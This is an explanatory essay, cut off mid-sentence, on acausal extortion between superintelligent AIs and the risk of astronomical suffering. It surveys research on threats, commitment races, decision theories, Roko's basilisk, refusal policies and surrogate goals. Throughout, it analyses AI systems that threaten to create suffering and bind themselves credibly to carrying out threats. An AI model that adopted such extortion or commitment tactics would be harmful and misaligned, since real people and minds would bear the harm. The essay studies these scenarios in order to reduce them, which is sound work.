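# Acausal extortion between superintelligences and the risk of astronomical suffering

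## The argument that threats between AIs could cause astronomical suffering

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Few people work on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) aims to reduce those that could come from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Tobias Baumann has also written about s-risks, on CLR's blog and a separate website. These researchers consider extortion one of the more plausible ways such suffering could come about. Very capable AI systems might threaten to create suffering to win concessions from agents that want to prevent it, and might then carry out some of the threats. In a more speculative version, the two sides never make contact, and each acts only on what it infers about the other.

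### Terms

The definition of an s-risk has changed over the years. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), an early paper on the link with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), defined it by quantity alone, as severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) for a time required suffering that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. A reader objected that this would count a fairly successful humanity as a catastrophe if it spread over many planets, each about as unhappy as Earth is now. CLR switched to a relative definition, which requires the suffering to be significant compared with the amount expected in the future anyway. Oddly, the same event can then be an s-risk for someone who expects little future suffering but not for someone who expects a lot.

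DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by origin. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when a civilisation runs vast simulations without caring whether the simulated creatures suffer. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals, happen without any agent's involvement. Agential s-risks are deliberate. Threats are agential s-risks, even though the threatener may not want suffering for its own sake.

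A threat is a declared or inferred policy of harming another agent, at some loss to oneself, unless that agent concedes something. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of threatening to kill someone unless they hand over money. The threatener is the agent that makes the threat, and the target is the agent it is meant to influence. Extortion is the use of threats to obtain something. Trade leaves both sides better off than if they had not dealt with each other, whereas the target of extortion would prefer never to have encountered the threatener. Baumann warns that it is quite difficult to build a mechanism that reliably distinguishes extortion from trade.

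An agent makes a commitment when it binds its future conduct. People do this with contracts and deposits. An AI might do it by altering itself, so DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* also counts a change to an agent's values or way of making decisions as a commitment.

Acausal extortion works through what agents infer about each other's decisions, with no signal or physical influence between them. The popular example is Roko's basilisk, an internet thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it. Whether inference alone could influence an agent's choice depends partly on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose based on its beliefs and values. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be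 the best news about the world, including news about what similar agents elsewhere are doing. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it follows the policy (a complete plan for every possible input) that would have looked best before it learned its situation.

### The premises

Baumann and the CLR writers spread the argument over several texts. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Some powerful agents will care a great deal about preventing suffering.
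2. The power to create suffering is therefore leverage over those agents.
3. Advanced AIs may be able to commit themselves credibly to carrying out threats.
4. Some threats will meet with refusal, and the threateners will carry them out.
5. The agents involved will command such resources that the resulting harm is astronomical.

The argument requires at least one agent that has resources and cares about suffering. An AI that is indifferent to people has no evident reason to make them suffer rather than let them die out. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, made this point in a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface to its 2020 research agenda. The reviewer concluded that conflict and executed threats were the most plausible path to the largest s-risks, those in which agents actively optimise for suffering. Even an indifferent AI could have a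 motive to threaten suffering if doing so might extract resources from an agent that wants to prevent it.

Baumann imagines an AI system that controls important financial resources and has inferred what humans want. A second system that wants those resources could threaten to do whatever violates human preferences most effectively, such as killing people. That threat would work because the first system objects to death, so the obvious threat against an agent most concerned about suffering would be to cause suffering. Giving AIs humane values would therefore not remove the danger, and might create targets for such threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar point in an overview of its work on multi-agent systems, saying that uncertainty about each other's resolve, or incompatible commitments, could lead to catastrophic conflict even between AIs that are each faithful to their own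 human principals.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), the agenda to which that preface belongs, names several abilities relevant to credibility that machine intelligence may transform: making commitments, modifying oneself or building successors, and modelling other agents. Unlike a person who swears revenge, a program that has deleted its option to relent can't back down. Clifton also observes that human law limits such commitments, because people typically can't ask the authorities to lock them up if they fail to carry out a threat. But machines lack the signs of anger that people evolved to show they mean a threat, and an AI whose workings nobody can interpret may have trouble proving that it has bound itself to anything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that credible commitments can stabilise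 mutually beneficial agreements as well as strengthen threats.

The premise about scale depends on space settlement and copying. DiGiovanni points out that AI labour scales in a way human labour does not, because code can be copied, and that a civilisation with resources far beyond Earth's could contain vastly more minds than exist today. Many of these would be digital. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer. If they cannot, a threatener would need biological victims, and there would probably be far fewer of them.

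### Who holds the argument, and how firmly

Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* calls threats "one of the most plausible mechanisms" for s-risks, but most of the post consists of questions. Baumann asks whether threats are the most likely route to a very bad future, and how much of the danger comes from extortion rather than retaliation, or from AI systems rather than humans.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its preface that strategic threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Expected suffering is probability multiplied by amount, so one can hold this view and still think that such threats will almost certainly never happen. DiGiovanni's guide rates the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview took a similar view of agential s-risks and argued that catastrophic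 conflict between AIs is more likely than many people concerned with the long-term future appreciate, though it acknowledged that some very smart people disagree.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved. The *Research* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists two current agendas. One is about the personas that language models acquire in training. The other is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. CLR says there that the 2020 agenda is still influential, especially on the bargaining work. DiGiovanni's new agenda is about catastrophic conflict in general between AIs that can make commitments, with extortion as one case.

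This argument is mainly about threats in general. None of the five premises requires the parties to be out of contact, and in Baumann's and Clifton's examples the threatener makes a demand that the target hears. The acausal form is peripheral. Baumann asks how agents that follow CDT, EDT or UDT would differ in making and attracting threats, but leaves the question open. The last part of Clifton's agenda covers the foundations of rational agency, including whether agents should consider non-causal links between their choices and outcomes. The most direct statement of the acausal form in CLR's collection comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on commitment races, a problem that arises first between agents who are in contact.

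### Why a threatener would carry out a threat

Suppose that a threatener demands something worth 10 to it. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 2 worse off and the target 100 worse off. After a refusal, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat and loses 2. A target that understands this will refuse, and a threatener that knows the target understands it will make no threat. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium if every step is still rational when its time comes. Clifton notes that by this standard, rational agents in a one-off encounter never carry out threats.

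A threatener can make its threats credible in several ways. If it deals with many targets, or with one target many times, it can build a reputation by carrying out its threats. Temperament can also make threats credible. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split of some money, and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits even though they lose money by doing so. Clifton suggests that AIs trained among other agents might pick up similar habits. The threatener can also commit beforehand, by removing its option to back down or by making backing down worse for itself.

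Assume it has done so, and let *p* be the chance that the target concedes. The threatener then expects

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2,

which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 1/6. At *p* = 0.5 the threatener expects to gain 4. The target expects to lose 50 in executed harm, on top of what it hands over when it concedes.

The target's loss of 100 is not part of the calculation of the threatener's expected gain, so the threshold would still be 1/6 if the loss were 100 million. If anything, a larger harm should make concession more likely, and Baumann remarks that a threatener may want to make its threat as big as possible for that reason. A target that could prove it concedes less than one time in six would give the threatener no reason to make the threat. The danger to the target is greatest when its probability of conceding is just above that threshold. At *p* = 0.2, the threat is barely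 worth making, with an expected gain of 0.4, but the target expects 80 in executed harm.

### The puzzle of perfect prediction

The calculation assumes that *p* reflects real uncertainty. Baumann considers what would happen if each agent could predict the other perfectly. If the threatener foresaw that the target would give in, it would make the threat, get what it demanded, and have nothing to carry out. If it foresaw a refusal, it would make no threat. In the example, *p* could then only be 1 or 0, and the 100 in harm would never occur. The target might still lose what the threatener demanded, so extortion could be common, but it would not cause the suffering that the argument is about.

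Baumann poses this as a question, and also asks how likely such conditions are in the scenarios that matter most. There is good reason to doubt that they would hold. A reader who commented on *Research priorities for preventing threats* observed that real AIs will probably be so complicated that it is hard to prove anything strong about their behaviour, even from their source code. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that agents in a conflict have an incentive to hide private information, which leaves their rivals with too little data to settle on one model of them. The errors need not be large to cause harm. If a target will never concede but the threatener believes there is a one-in-five chance that it will, the threatener expects the threat to be profitable and ends up doing the full 100 in harm.

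The same reader also suggested that a threatener could commit to its threat whatever the target's policy is, and make this believable "because I won't read your source code". The target then can't deter the threatener with a known policy of refusing, as it could if the threatener checked first. This avoids Baumann's puzzle, which depends on perfect prediction, because the threatener gives up that prediction. But the threatener loses 2 every time a target refuses, so in the example the policy makes sense only if it expects more than a sixth of its targets to give in. Targets can likewise commit to refusing without looking at who is threatening them. When two such agents meet, the threatener carries out the threat, even though neither has made a mistake in its reasoning at that moment.

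In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni gives a less contrived reason for an agent to avoid learning what a rival has committed to. The agent may intend to adopt a sophisticated bargaining policy but be unable, for now, to prove that it has. In the meantime, the rival could rush to commit to high demands, which is only worth doing if the agent will learn of the commitment and be influenced by it. By blocking incoming information until it is ready, the agent removes the rival's reason to rush. DiGiovanni concedes that this is risky, since the rival might do the same.

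### Commitment races

Agents can also make incompatible commitments without choosing to remain ignorant of each other's, because information takes time to arrive. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two AIs in dispute over a resource, each able to lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Because each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. The demands add up to 120% and neither successor can lower its demand, so each does whatever it is bound to do if they disagree.

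The obvious fix is a conditional commitment to demand 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough. An AI may prefer to keep its demand fixed because it expects others to demand more if they see that it will back down when demands clash.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect to benefit. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. In a game of Chicken, a driver can commit by throwing the steering wheel out of the window so that the other has to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

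Clifton models commitments to threats as a game of this kind. If neither player commits, both get 0; if one does, it gets 1 and the other loses 1; if both do, each loses 10. In one equilibrium, each player commits at random with a probability of one in ten, so both commit, causing a crash, in one encounter out of a hundred. If the loss from a crash rises from 10 to 1,000, the probability of committing falls to one in a thousand and crashes happen once in a million encounters. This is reassuring because it implies that the expected loss from crashes falls as the stakes rise. But the result holds only if each player is right about how often the other commits, and DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining explicitly does not assume that AIs will have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments or play an equilibrium.

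Kokotajlo argues that even a very clever AI could stumble into such a catastrophe, because the race rewards committing early, before thinking for long. In his example, two AIs each sensibly resolve to resist and punish bullies. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable formulas for a fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the AIs meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. Clifton finds the same problem with a proposed remedy, a commitment to carry out one's threat only if the other side rejects a specified split. The remedy works if both sides use the same formula to choose the split, but can fail otherwise.

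A little experimental evidence suggests that this kind of mismatch arises without malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports tests in which researchers paired agents from separate training runs of LOLA, an algorithm for training AI agents that interact with one another. The pairs did well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In a game with two cooperative outcomes, each favoring a different player, they often reached a result that was worse for both than another available one. The agents were simple and made no threats, so the tests support the claim about incompatible policies but have little bearing on extortion.

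Some writers have hoped that superintelligent agents could solve the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a weaker claim instead, that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

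In these races, "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other while making up their minds, not to clock time. An agent can learn about another by reasoning about it, without any message, which is why trying to resist acausal influence makes sense. On this account, adopting UDT is like making many commitments at once, and there is strong pressure to do it early. Kokotajlo thinks that acausal bargaining intensifies the race, because the other parties respond to an agent's actual reasoning and so cannot be bluffed, and that threats become easier to make credible. The essay carries the label "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". It contains no worked model of the acausal case and instead refers to earlier discussions by other people.

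## Whether extortion could work without contact, and how likely it is

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) quotes AI researcher Andrew Critch's illustration of acausal trade. Two civilisations can never reach each other. One values animal welfare and the other values paperclips. The first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives, each because it has worked out that the other will do its part. The trade becomes extortion if the second civilisation instead makes animals miserable unless the first makes paperclips. The threatener creates the suffering in its own territory, which gives it leverage because the target cares about suffering wherever it happens.

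### What the threat requires

At least four things have to be true for this to work:

1. The target exists, has something the threatener wants, and cares about something the threatener can harm.
2. The target infers the threatener's policy, including what it must do to avoid the harm.
3. The threatener infers how the target will respond.
4. The threatener really would pay the cost of following through.

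The parties need not be alike. According to *Acausal Trade*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, they need not know that the other exists, and may have to estimate the probability that an agent with given values exists. This requirement is easy to meet for trade but causes a problem for extortion, because a threatener that guesses wrong spends resources on a threat against an agent that does not exist.

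The numerical example from the previous section shows how much the second condition matters. A concession was worth 10 to the threatener, and following through cost it 2. Let *r* be the share of targets that infer the threat at all, and let *p* be the chance that a target concedes once it has done so. If the threatener can't tell the targets that never worked out its policy from those that worked it out and refused, it has to punish both. Per target, it expects

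10*rp* − 2(1 − *rp*) = 12*rp* − 2.

The threat is worth making only if *r* × *p* exceeds 1/6, so at *p* = 0.5, *r* must exceed 1/3. If half of the supposed targets don't exist and the threatener can't tell which, *r* must exceed 2/3.

A threatener that can tell the oblivious from the refusers can spare the oblivious. Its expected gain per target is then *r*(12*p* − 2), which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 1/6, however small *r* is. If *r* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, a threatener that cannot tell them apart gains 0.4 per target and does 80 in harm, 60 of it because of targets that never knew of any threat. A threatener that can tell them apart gains 1.6 and does 20 in harm. The threatener therefore has a reason to find out which targets have understood the threat, and a target that expects this has a reason not to look for threats.

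One suggestion is that each side could learn enough about the other through simulation. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that a simulation of a world like ours, run for any purpose, would contain information about who ends up with power after advanced AI, what they value, and whether they want to deal acausally. Someone who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell that information to someone who wants to trade acausally. The suggestion is about trade, but the same information would be useful to an extorter.

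### What the decision theories recommend

A CDT threatener that has inferred a refusal does nothing, because following through lowers its payoff by 2 and can't cause a distant target to have conceded. It has no reason to commit itself beforehand either, since the commitment has no effect on a target it can't reach. An EDT threatener also stops once it is sure of the refusal. If it has to act while still unsure, its resolve may be evidence that targets who model it tend to concede, which may give it reason to follow through. UDT is the most dangerous of the three in this case. If enough targets give in, the policy that looked best in advance is to punish refusers, and a UDT threatener accepts the loss of 2 even when it knows that this particular target has refused.

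CDT again tells the target to refuse, because conceding can't cause a distant threatener to hold back. EDT may tell it to concede, if conceding would be good news about what the threatener is doing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example of how expensive this can be. An AI that plays the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and can predict the AI perfectly, sends it a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. On receiving the message, an EDT agent pays, because paying means that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses gets the message only when the scandal is real, and its expected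 loss is $0.6 million. The researcher has no power over the scandal, so the message is not strictly a threat. But the EDT agent pays only because paying is good news, which is also the only reason a target could have to concede to a threatener it has no contact with.

CDT refuses in that case but does badly in another of their examples, where the researcher can release a dormant computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only if confident that the AI will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus is out, because paying is then cheaper, so the researcher releases it. UDT recommends refusing, so the researcher leaves a UDT agent alone.

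A CDT agent that foresaw this would bind itself to refuse. But if the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original source code and will base the prediction on that, binding itself looks pointless to the agent, because CDT treats the copy's behaviour as independent of anything the agent does now. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. This matters when a threatener models its target before meeting it. A UDT agent reasons that the copy will decide as it does, so it adopts the policy of refusing.

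All of this assumes that an agent can work out what would be different elsewhere if its own decision procedure gave a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, formalise a close relative of UDT. CDT picks the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*),

where V is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, and "do" means setting the act by hand and updating only its effects. Functional decision theory (FDT) sets the output of the decision procedure instead:

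E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Here *P* is the agent's beliefs and *G* is a graph of what depends on what, including which other minds are running or modelling the same procedure. The agent needs *G* before it can calculate anything. Yudkowsky and Soares call deducing such dependencies from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory. For two superintelligences out of contact, *G* would have to specify how the target's reasoning depends on the threatener's, which is what is in dispute.

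It is also unclear whether AIs will use any of these non-causal theories. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni finds no clear selection pressure towards them. A CDT agent can commit in advance to whatever policy it expects to benefit it, and some reinforcement learning algorithms favour CDT-like behaviour even when somebody is predicting what the agent will do. If most powerful agents behave this way, few would attempt purely acausal extortion or fall victim to it, though ordinary threats would be unaffected.

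### Roko's basilisk

In Roko's basilisk, a future AI threatens people who live before it exists. Those people can affect whether it is created, so anyone certain that it would punish those who didn't help would have an ordinary causal reason to help. The weak point is the AI's motive for punishing, because by the time it can punish anyone, they have already helped or not helped.

The first of several objections in a 2014 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Raemon reproduces for worried newcomers to LessWrong, is that carrying out a threat uses up resources and can't change the past. Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter, because the argument relies on causal decision theory, and many people who reject that theory's advice to defect against a rational partner in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma would have to reject this argument too.

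The other objections don't depend on CDT. Even two agents who both want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma need detailed knowledge of each other, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed by a future AI, even if they tried. The AI would also have a reason to bluff, since it would want people to believe the threat but would then prefer not to use resources carrying it out.

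The bluffing objection can be quantified. At *p* = 0.5, a threatener that follows through expects a payoff of 4, as before, while a bluffer whose targets concede just as often expects 5. Following through is the better policy only if targets detect bluffs often enough that they concede to bluffers less than 40% of the time. A human who vaguely imagines a future AI will behave the same way whether or not the AI is sincere, so the AI gains nothing by being sincere.

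One commenter on Raemon's essay asked why the AI couldn't punish people anyway, if doing so made cooperation slightly more likely. In principle a slight difference could be enough. If a concession were worth 10,000 instead of 10, sincerity would be worthwhile once it raised the rate of conceding by a little over one in ten thousand. But some difference is necessary, and it has to come from the target's insight into the AI, because a bluffer benefits equally from the target's general level of fear.

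People also have little idea what a future extorter would want them to do. Two possible AIs might each punish anyone who helped the other. Many different AIs could demand help coming into existence, and making one more likely makes its rivals less likely. People therefore couldn't satisfy them all, even if almost any AI would predictably make that demand, as the usual reply goes.

These are good reasons for people not to worry about being blackmailed themselves, but weaker reasons to think that superintelligences are safe from each other. Another commenter on Raemon's essay agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed", whether or not the AI is aligned, because the argument would then no longer apply. The commenter thinks that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems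 that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. The commenter therefore wants AIs whose philosophical competence keeps pace with their other abilities, so that the AIs can correct their users' mistakes.

Yudkowsky allows that two AIs with strong knowledge of each other might be able to cooperate with confidence. But cooperation gives both of them a motive to acquire that knowledge, while a target of extortion has no such motive. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to that trouble just to give a blackmailer an incentive to follow through. A superintelligence could decline to look for the same reason. However, it might want to study distant agents in order to trade with them, and could learn about their threats in the process.

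### Refusing as a policy

If threateners choose their policies in response to their targets' policies, they have no reason to threaten a target they know will refuse. This is the main reason some people expect acausal extortion to be rare among sophisticated agents.

Some philosophers think that refusing blackmail can't be rational once the threat has been made. *On Functional Decision Theory*, written by a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no future blackmailers to deter. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. The referee calls this insane, because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid that, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. The dispute may matter less than it seems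 for predicting what AIs will do. As the referee also points out, a CDT agent with a vengeful streak would refuse too, since it would rather suffer than let the blackmailer win. An AI's designers could therefore get it to refuse by giving it that preference instead of a new decision theory.

A more serious problem, described earlier, is that threateners can also commit unconditionally. DiGiovanni describes the mistake as assuming that the other side will choose its policy in response to yours, when you have deliberately not chosen yours in response to theirs. UDT prevents commitments that overlook an obvious contingency, but two updateless agents that each ignore the other's demand are still playing Chicken.

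In the running example, the target loses 100 if the threatener carries out the threat and 10 if it concedes (assuming it values what it hands over as much as the threatener does). Suppose a share *t* of threateners will follow through whatever the target's policy is, and the rest threaten only targets that give in. A target that always refuses expects to lose 100*t* per threatener, while one that always concedes is threatened by all of them and loses 10 each time. Refusing is therefore better only when *t* is below one in ten. Unconditional threats, as before, are profitable only when more than a sixth of targets concede. Each side's best policy depends on how common stubborn agents are on the other side, which neither can check without contact.

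The target could compromise by conceding at random, just too rarely to make the threat worthwhile. In the example this means conceding slightly less than one time in six, so it hardly helps. The compromise works much better when the threatener would lose a lot by following through. If it would lose 100, the target could concede slightly less than ten times in eleven without making the threat worthwhile. But the target needs a fair idea of how much the threatener would lose, and the threatener has to know and care that the target is doing this.

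It would also help if all capable agents reasoned about bargaining in the same way, since each could then count on the others to settle on fair policies. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Agents that accept the same decision theory may still model the situation differently or start from different beliefs about whom they are likely to face, and they may have to choose before they are wise enough to converge. Even so, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to largely avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects mainly to how confident others are about this.

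### Norms among many parties

Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy*, which Raemon quotes at length, rejects the picture of two superintelligences simulating each other, because the simulations would nest without end. Agents can avoid this by using short proofs, and one of Critch's tools for this is Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both agents cooperate, and suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. The lemma then gives a six-line proof of *x*, so both agents cooperate.

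Critch also thinks that one-to-one deals are inefficient. In his view, a civilisation does better to work out what distant civilisations in general would value, and to help decide which norms they should all support, including by refusing to trade with those who break them. He thinks the most likely norms are familiar ones such as respect for boundaries, which means not entering another's home, body or region of space without consent. A lone extorter in such a society would face many parties with a shared interest in making extortion unprofitable.

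This picture is probably a better starting point than the basilisk, but it offers limited protection. If a target can quickly prove what another agent will do, it can also prove that the agent's threat is sincere, which helps threateners. The boundary norm also doesn't fit acausal threats well. An acausal threatener never enters the target's territory, so the norm forbids its conduct only if it also protects the minds that the threatener creates in its own territory, and those minds have no bargaining power. Critch does not claim that the norms enforce themselves, and strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them. Raemon compares humanity's position to that of a child in a room full of adults, "some friendly, others not".

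### Estimates

The only available estimates are personal guesses from online discussions. One participant thought it unlikely that extorters get more than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them, and suggested that the marginal gains from acausal trade might be worth about 10% of the value of our universe, but was "wildly uncertain" about both figures. The 5% figure is a poor guide to suffering because it is a guess about how much extorters obtain, and the harm comes from the threats that fail.

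In a 2017 discussion, an AI safety researcher guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than extinction and similar catastrophes, and that the available ways of reducing s-risks were perhaps 10 times less effective. Together, these guesses imply that an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times worse to deserve equal effort. The guesses cover all s-risks, so acausal ones must be less probable still. The researcher thought that conflict was one of the few scenarios that made sense, and that making our civilisation harder to extort was the best concrete measure, though much less urgent than aligning AI.

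Others disagree more sharply. One forum user suggested that the most important s-risk may be an AI elsewhere in the multiverse acausally blackmailing ours, and another replied that the idea sounded lunatic. A third takes acausal reasoning seriously but prefers to study ordinary conflict between AIs, which has plenty of precedent in human history.

Participants in the 2017 discussion also disagreed about whether civilisations that hate suffering make the problem better or worse. The researcher who gave the hundredfold estimate argued that almost all s-risks exist because of such civilisations, since nobody would threaten to create suffering if nobody minded it. On this view, someone who cared only about suffering should be reluctant to add another such civilisation, even by saving our own from extinction. Another participant thought it equally plausible that these civilisations reduce total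 suffering, by preventing it at home and trading with others to prevent it elsewhere, and wanted to keep civilisation going until it could answer the question properly. The researcher accepted that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for someone committed to a purely suffering-focused view.

The researcher guessed that mature civilisations of this kind reduce s-risk. Immature ones are tempting targets because they hate suffering and haven't yet learned to resist extortion, but they have almost no influence over what happens. Mature ones would give threateners little extra incentive to make threats. This guess depends on refusal policies working as their supporters hope.

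## How surrogate goals would redirect threats

Policies of refusal are meant to make threats unprofitable. Surrogate goals are designed on the assumption that agents will sometimes make threats anyway and that some of those threats will fail. A surrogate goal is an added goal, unimportant to an agent's original values, that is meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Baumann's 2017 post named the idea and made it public.

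Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, Alice changes her values so that she also strongly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. If U is her original utility function and V represents her new aversion to the sphere, she now maximises U + V. Provided V has enough weight, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If Alice refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice stays alive.

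Alice may well give in, because the sphere would be horrendous by her new values and, ideally, she responds to the new threat just as she would have responded to the old one. So a surrogate goal doesn't stop extorters from gaining resources and becoming more powerful as a result. It removes only the harm of executed threats, but that harm could be astronomical.

In the running example, the threatener expects to gain 4 from a target that concedes half the time. Suppose that a surrogate threat costs 1.9 to carry out instead of 2, and that the target concedes to it equally often. The threatener then expects

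10 × 0.5 − 1.9 × 0.5 = 4.05,

so it prefers the surrogate threat. The target's expected executed harm, judged by its original values, falls from 50 to 0. It still hands over what the threatener wants half the time.

People can't easily rewrite their own values like this, though Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work similarly. Developers could more realistically build a surrogate goal into an AI. The AI may not need new preferences. DiGiovanni describes a weaker condition, concession equivalence, which requires that a target be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out.

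### What the new goal has to be like

The new goal should make no difference until somebody makes a threat. An agent that starts pursuing something else will usually do worse by its original values, so Baumann picks something very rare. Because platinum spheres of exactly that size hardly ever occur naturally, Alice can keep pursuing her original goals. A more elegant version keeps the goal dormant until a threat triggers it, so that Alice minds only the spheres that people make to threaten her. This requires a reliable way of telling threats from trade. Dormancy would also let Alice adopt the goal of preventing an outcome she considers ideal, in which case an executed threat would bring about something close to utopia. Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle.

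It should also be hard to threaten both goals at once. If Alice's added goal were to prevent murder, one death threat would target both. An unrelated goal is better, but Bob may still threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere, because he wants the biggest threat possible. Baumann therefore suggests an aversion that grows without limit as the sphere gets larger, so that Bob can make his threat bigger by using more platinum rather than adding a death threat.

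What Bob threatens depends on what he believes about Alice's values. If he thinks she is faking the change, he will threaten her life. Alice is then no worse off than if she had never changed, because she still cares about her life and responds to such threats. But once she has changed, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, since telling people that she hates platinum spheres invites them to threaten her with one. Announcing the change is easier before she makes it. Advanced AIs might avoid this difficulty, because a threatener could accurately simulate its target, or developers could give an AI its surrogate goal from the start.

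Even moderate doubt can remove a threatener's reason to prefer the surrogate threat. Suppose the threatener in the running example is 90% sure that the surrogate goal is real, and expects a target without one to ignore the surrogate threat. Its estimate of the chance of a concession falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so it will prefer the surrogate threat only if carrying it out costs less than about 0.9. If it is 80% sure, even a surrogate threat that costs nothing is only as good as the ordinary one. DiGiovanni proposes compensating threateners for this risk by lowering the cost of carrying out surrogate threats, but in this example no cost reduction is enough once confidence falls below 80%.

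Finally, adopting a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive to threateners as before. If it makes threats less attractive, threateners may punish agents for adopting surrogate goals. They would target the original goal, because an agent still cares about that goal when deciding whether to adopt a surrogate. Baumann therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before taking any measure that threateners would resent, such as committing never to give in, so that any punishment for that measure targets the surrogate goal.

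But if the change makes threats more attractive, there will be more extortion. The small discount in the example already lowers the concession rate at which threats become profitable from 16.7% to 16.0%. The right balance is also hard to maintain over time. Better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, or other industries could use up the platinum. Baumann would like the surrogate goal to vary with circumstances so that it stays about as easy to threaten as the original. For an AI whose goal is to prevent suffering in simulated minds, a natural choice might be an aversion to some meaningless computation that needs the same hardware and energy as simulating those minds.

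Other agents complicate matters further. Alice's relatives don't want her to die either. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on Alice, whereas a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, so Bob may go back to threatening her life. If people with different original goals all share one surrogate goal, the others may also lose resources when one of them is threatened. Baumann's ideal is to map original goals to surrogate goals in a way that preserves the distances between them, so that agents with similar original goals have similar surrogate goals. But any such mapping is arbitrary, and agents would have to settle on the same one. Some might also gain by deviating, for example by choosing a rarer surrogate goal that attracts fewer threats.

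### Where the requirements conflict

An agent can't keep threats exactly as attractive as before if it doesn't know what they cost. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that threateners may have private information about this. Suppose the target believes that ordinary threats cost 2 to carry out and chooses a surrogate at 1.9. One threatener can do the ordinary harm for 1.5, so it threatens the original goal. To deflect it, the target needs a surrogate that costs less than 1.5, say 1.4. But every threatener can then use the surrogate at 1.4, and threats become profitable against targets that concede only about one time in eight.

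Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let *o* be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and *s* its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Both are usually negative, and only the threatener knows them. Assuming that the surrogate goal is perfectly credible, the threatener targets it whenever *s* is greater than *o*. If *T* is the target's loss from an executed threat and *q* is the probability that the threatener follows through, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

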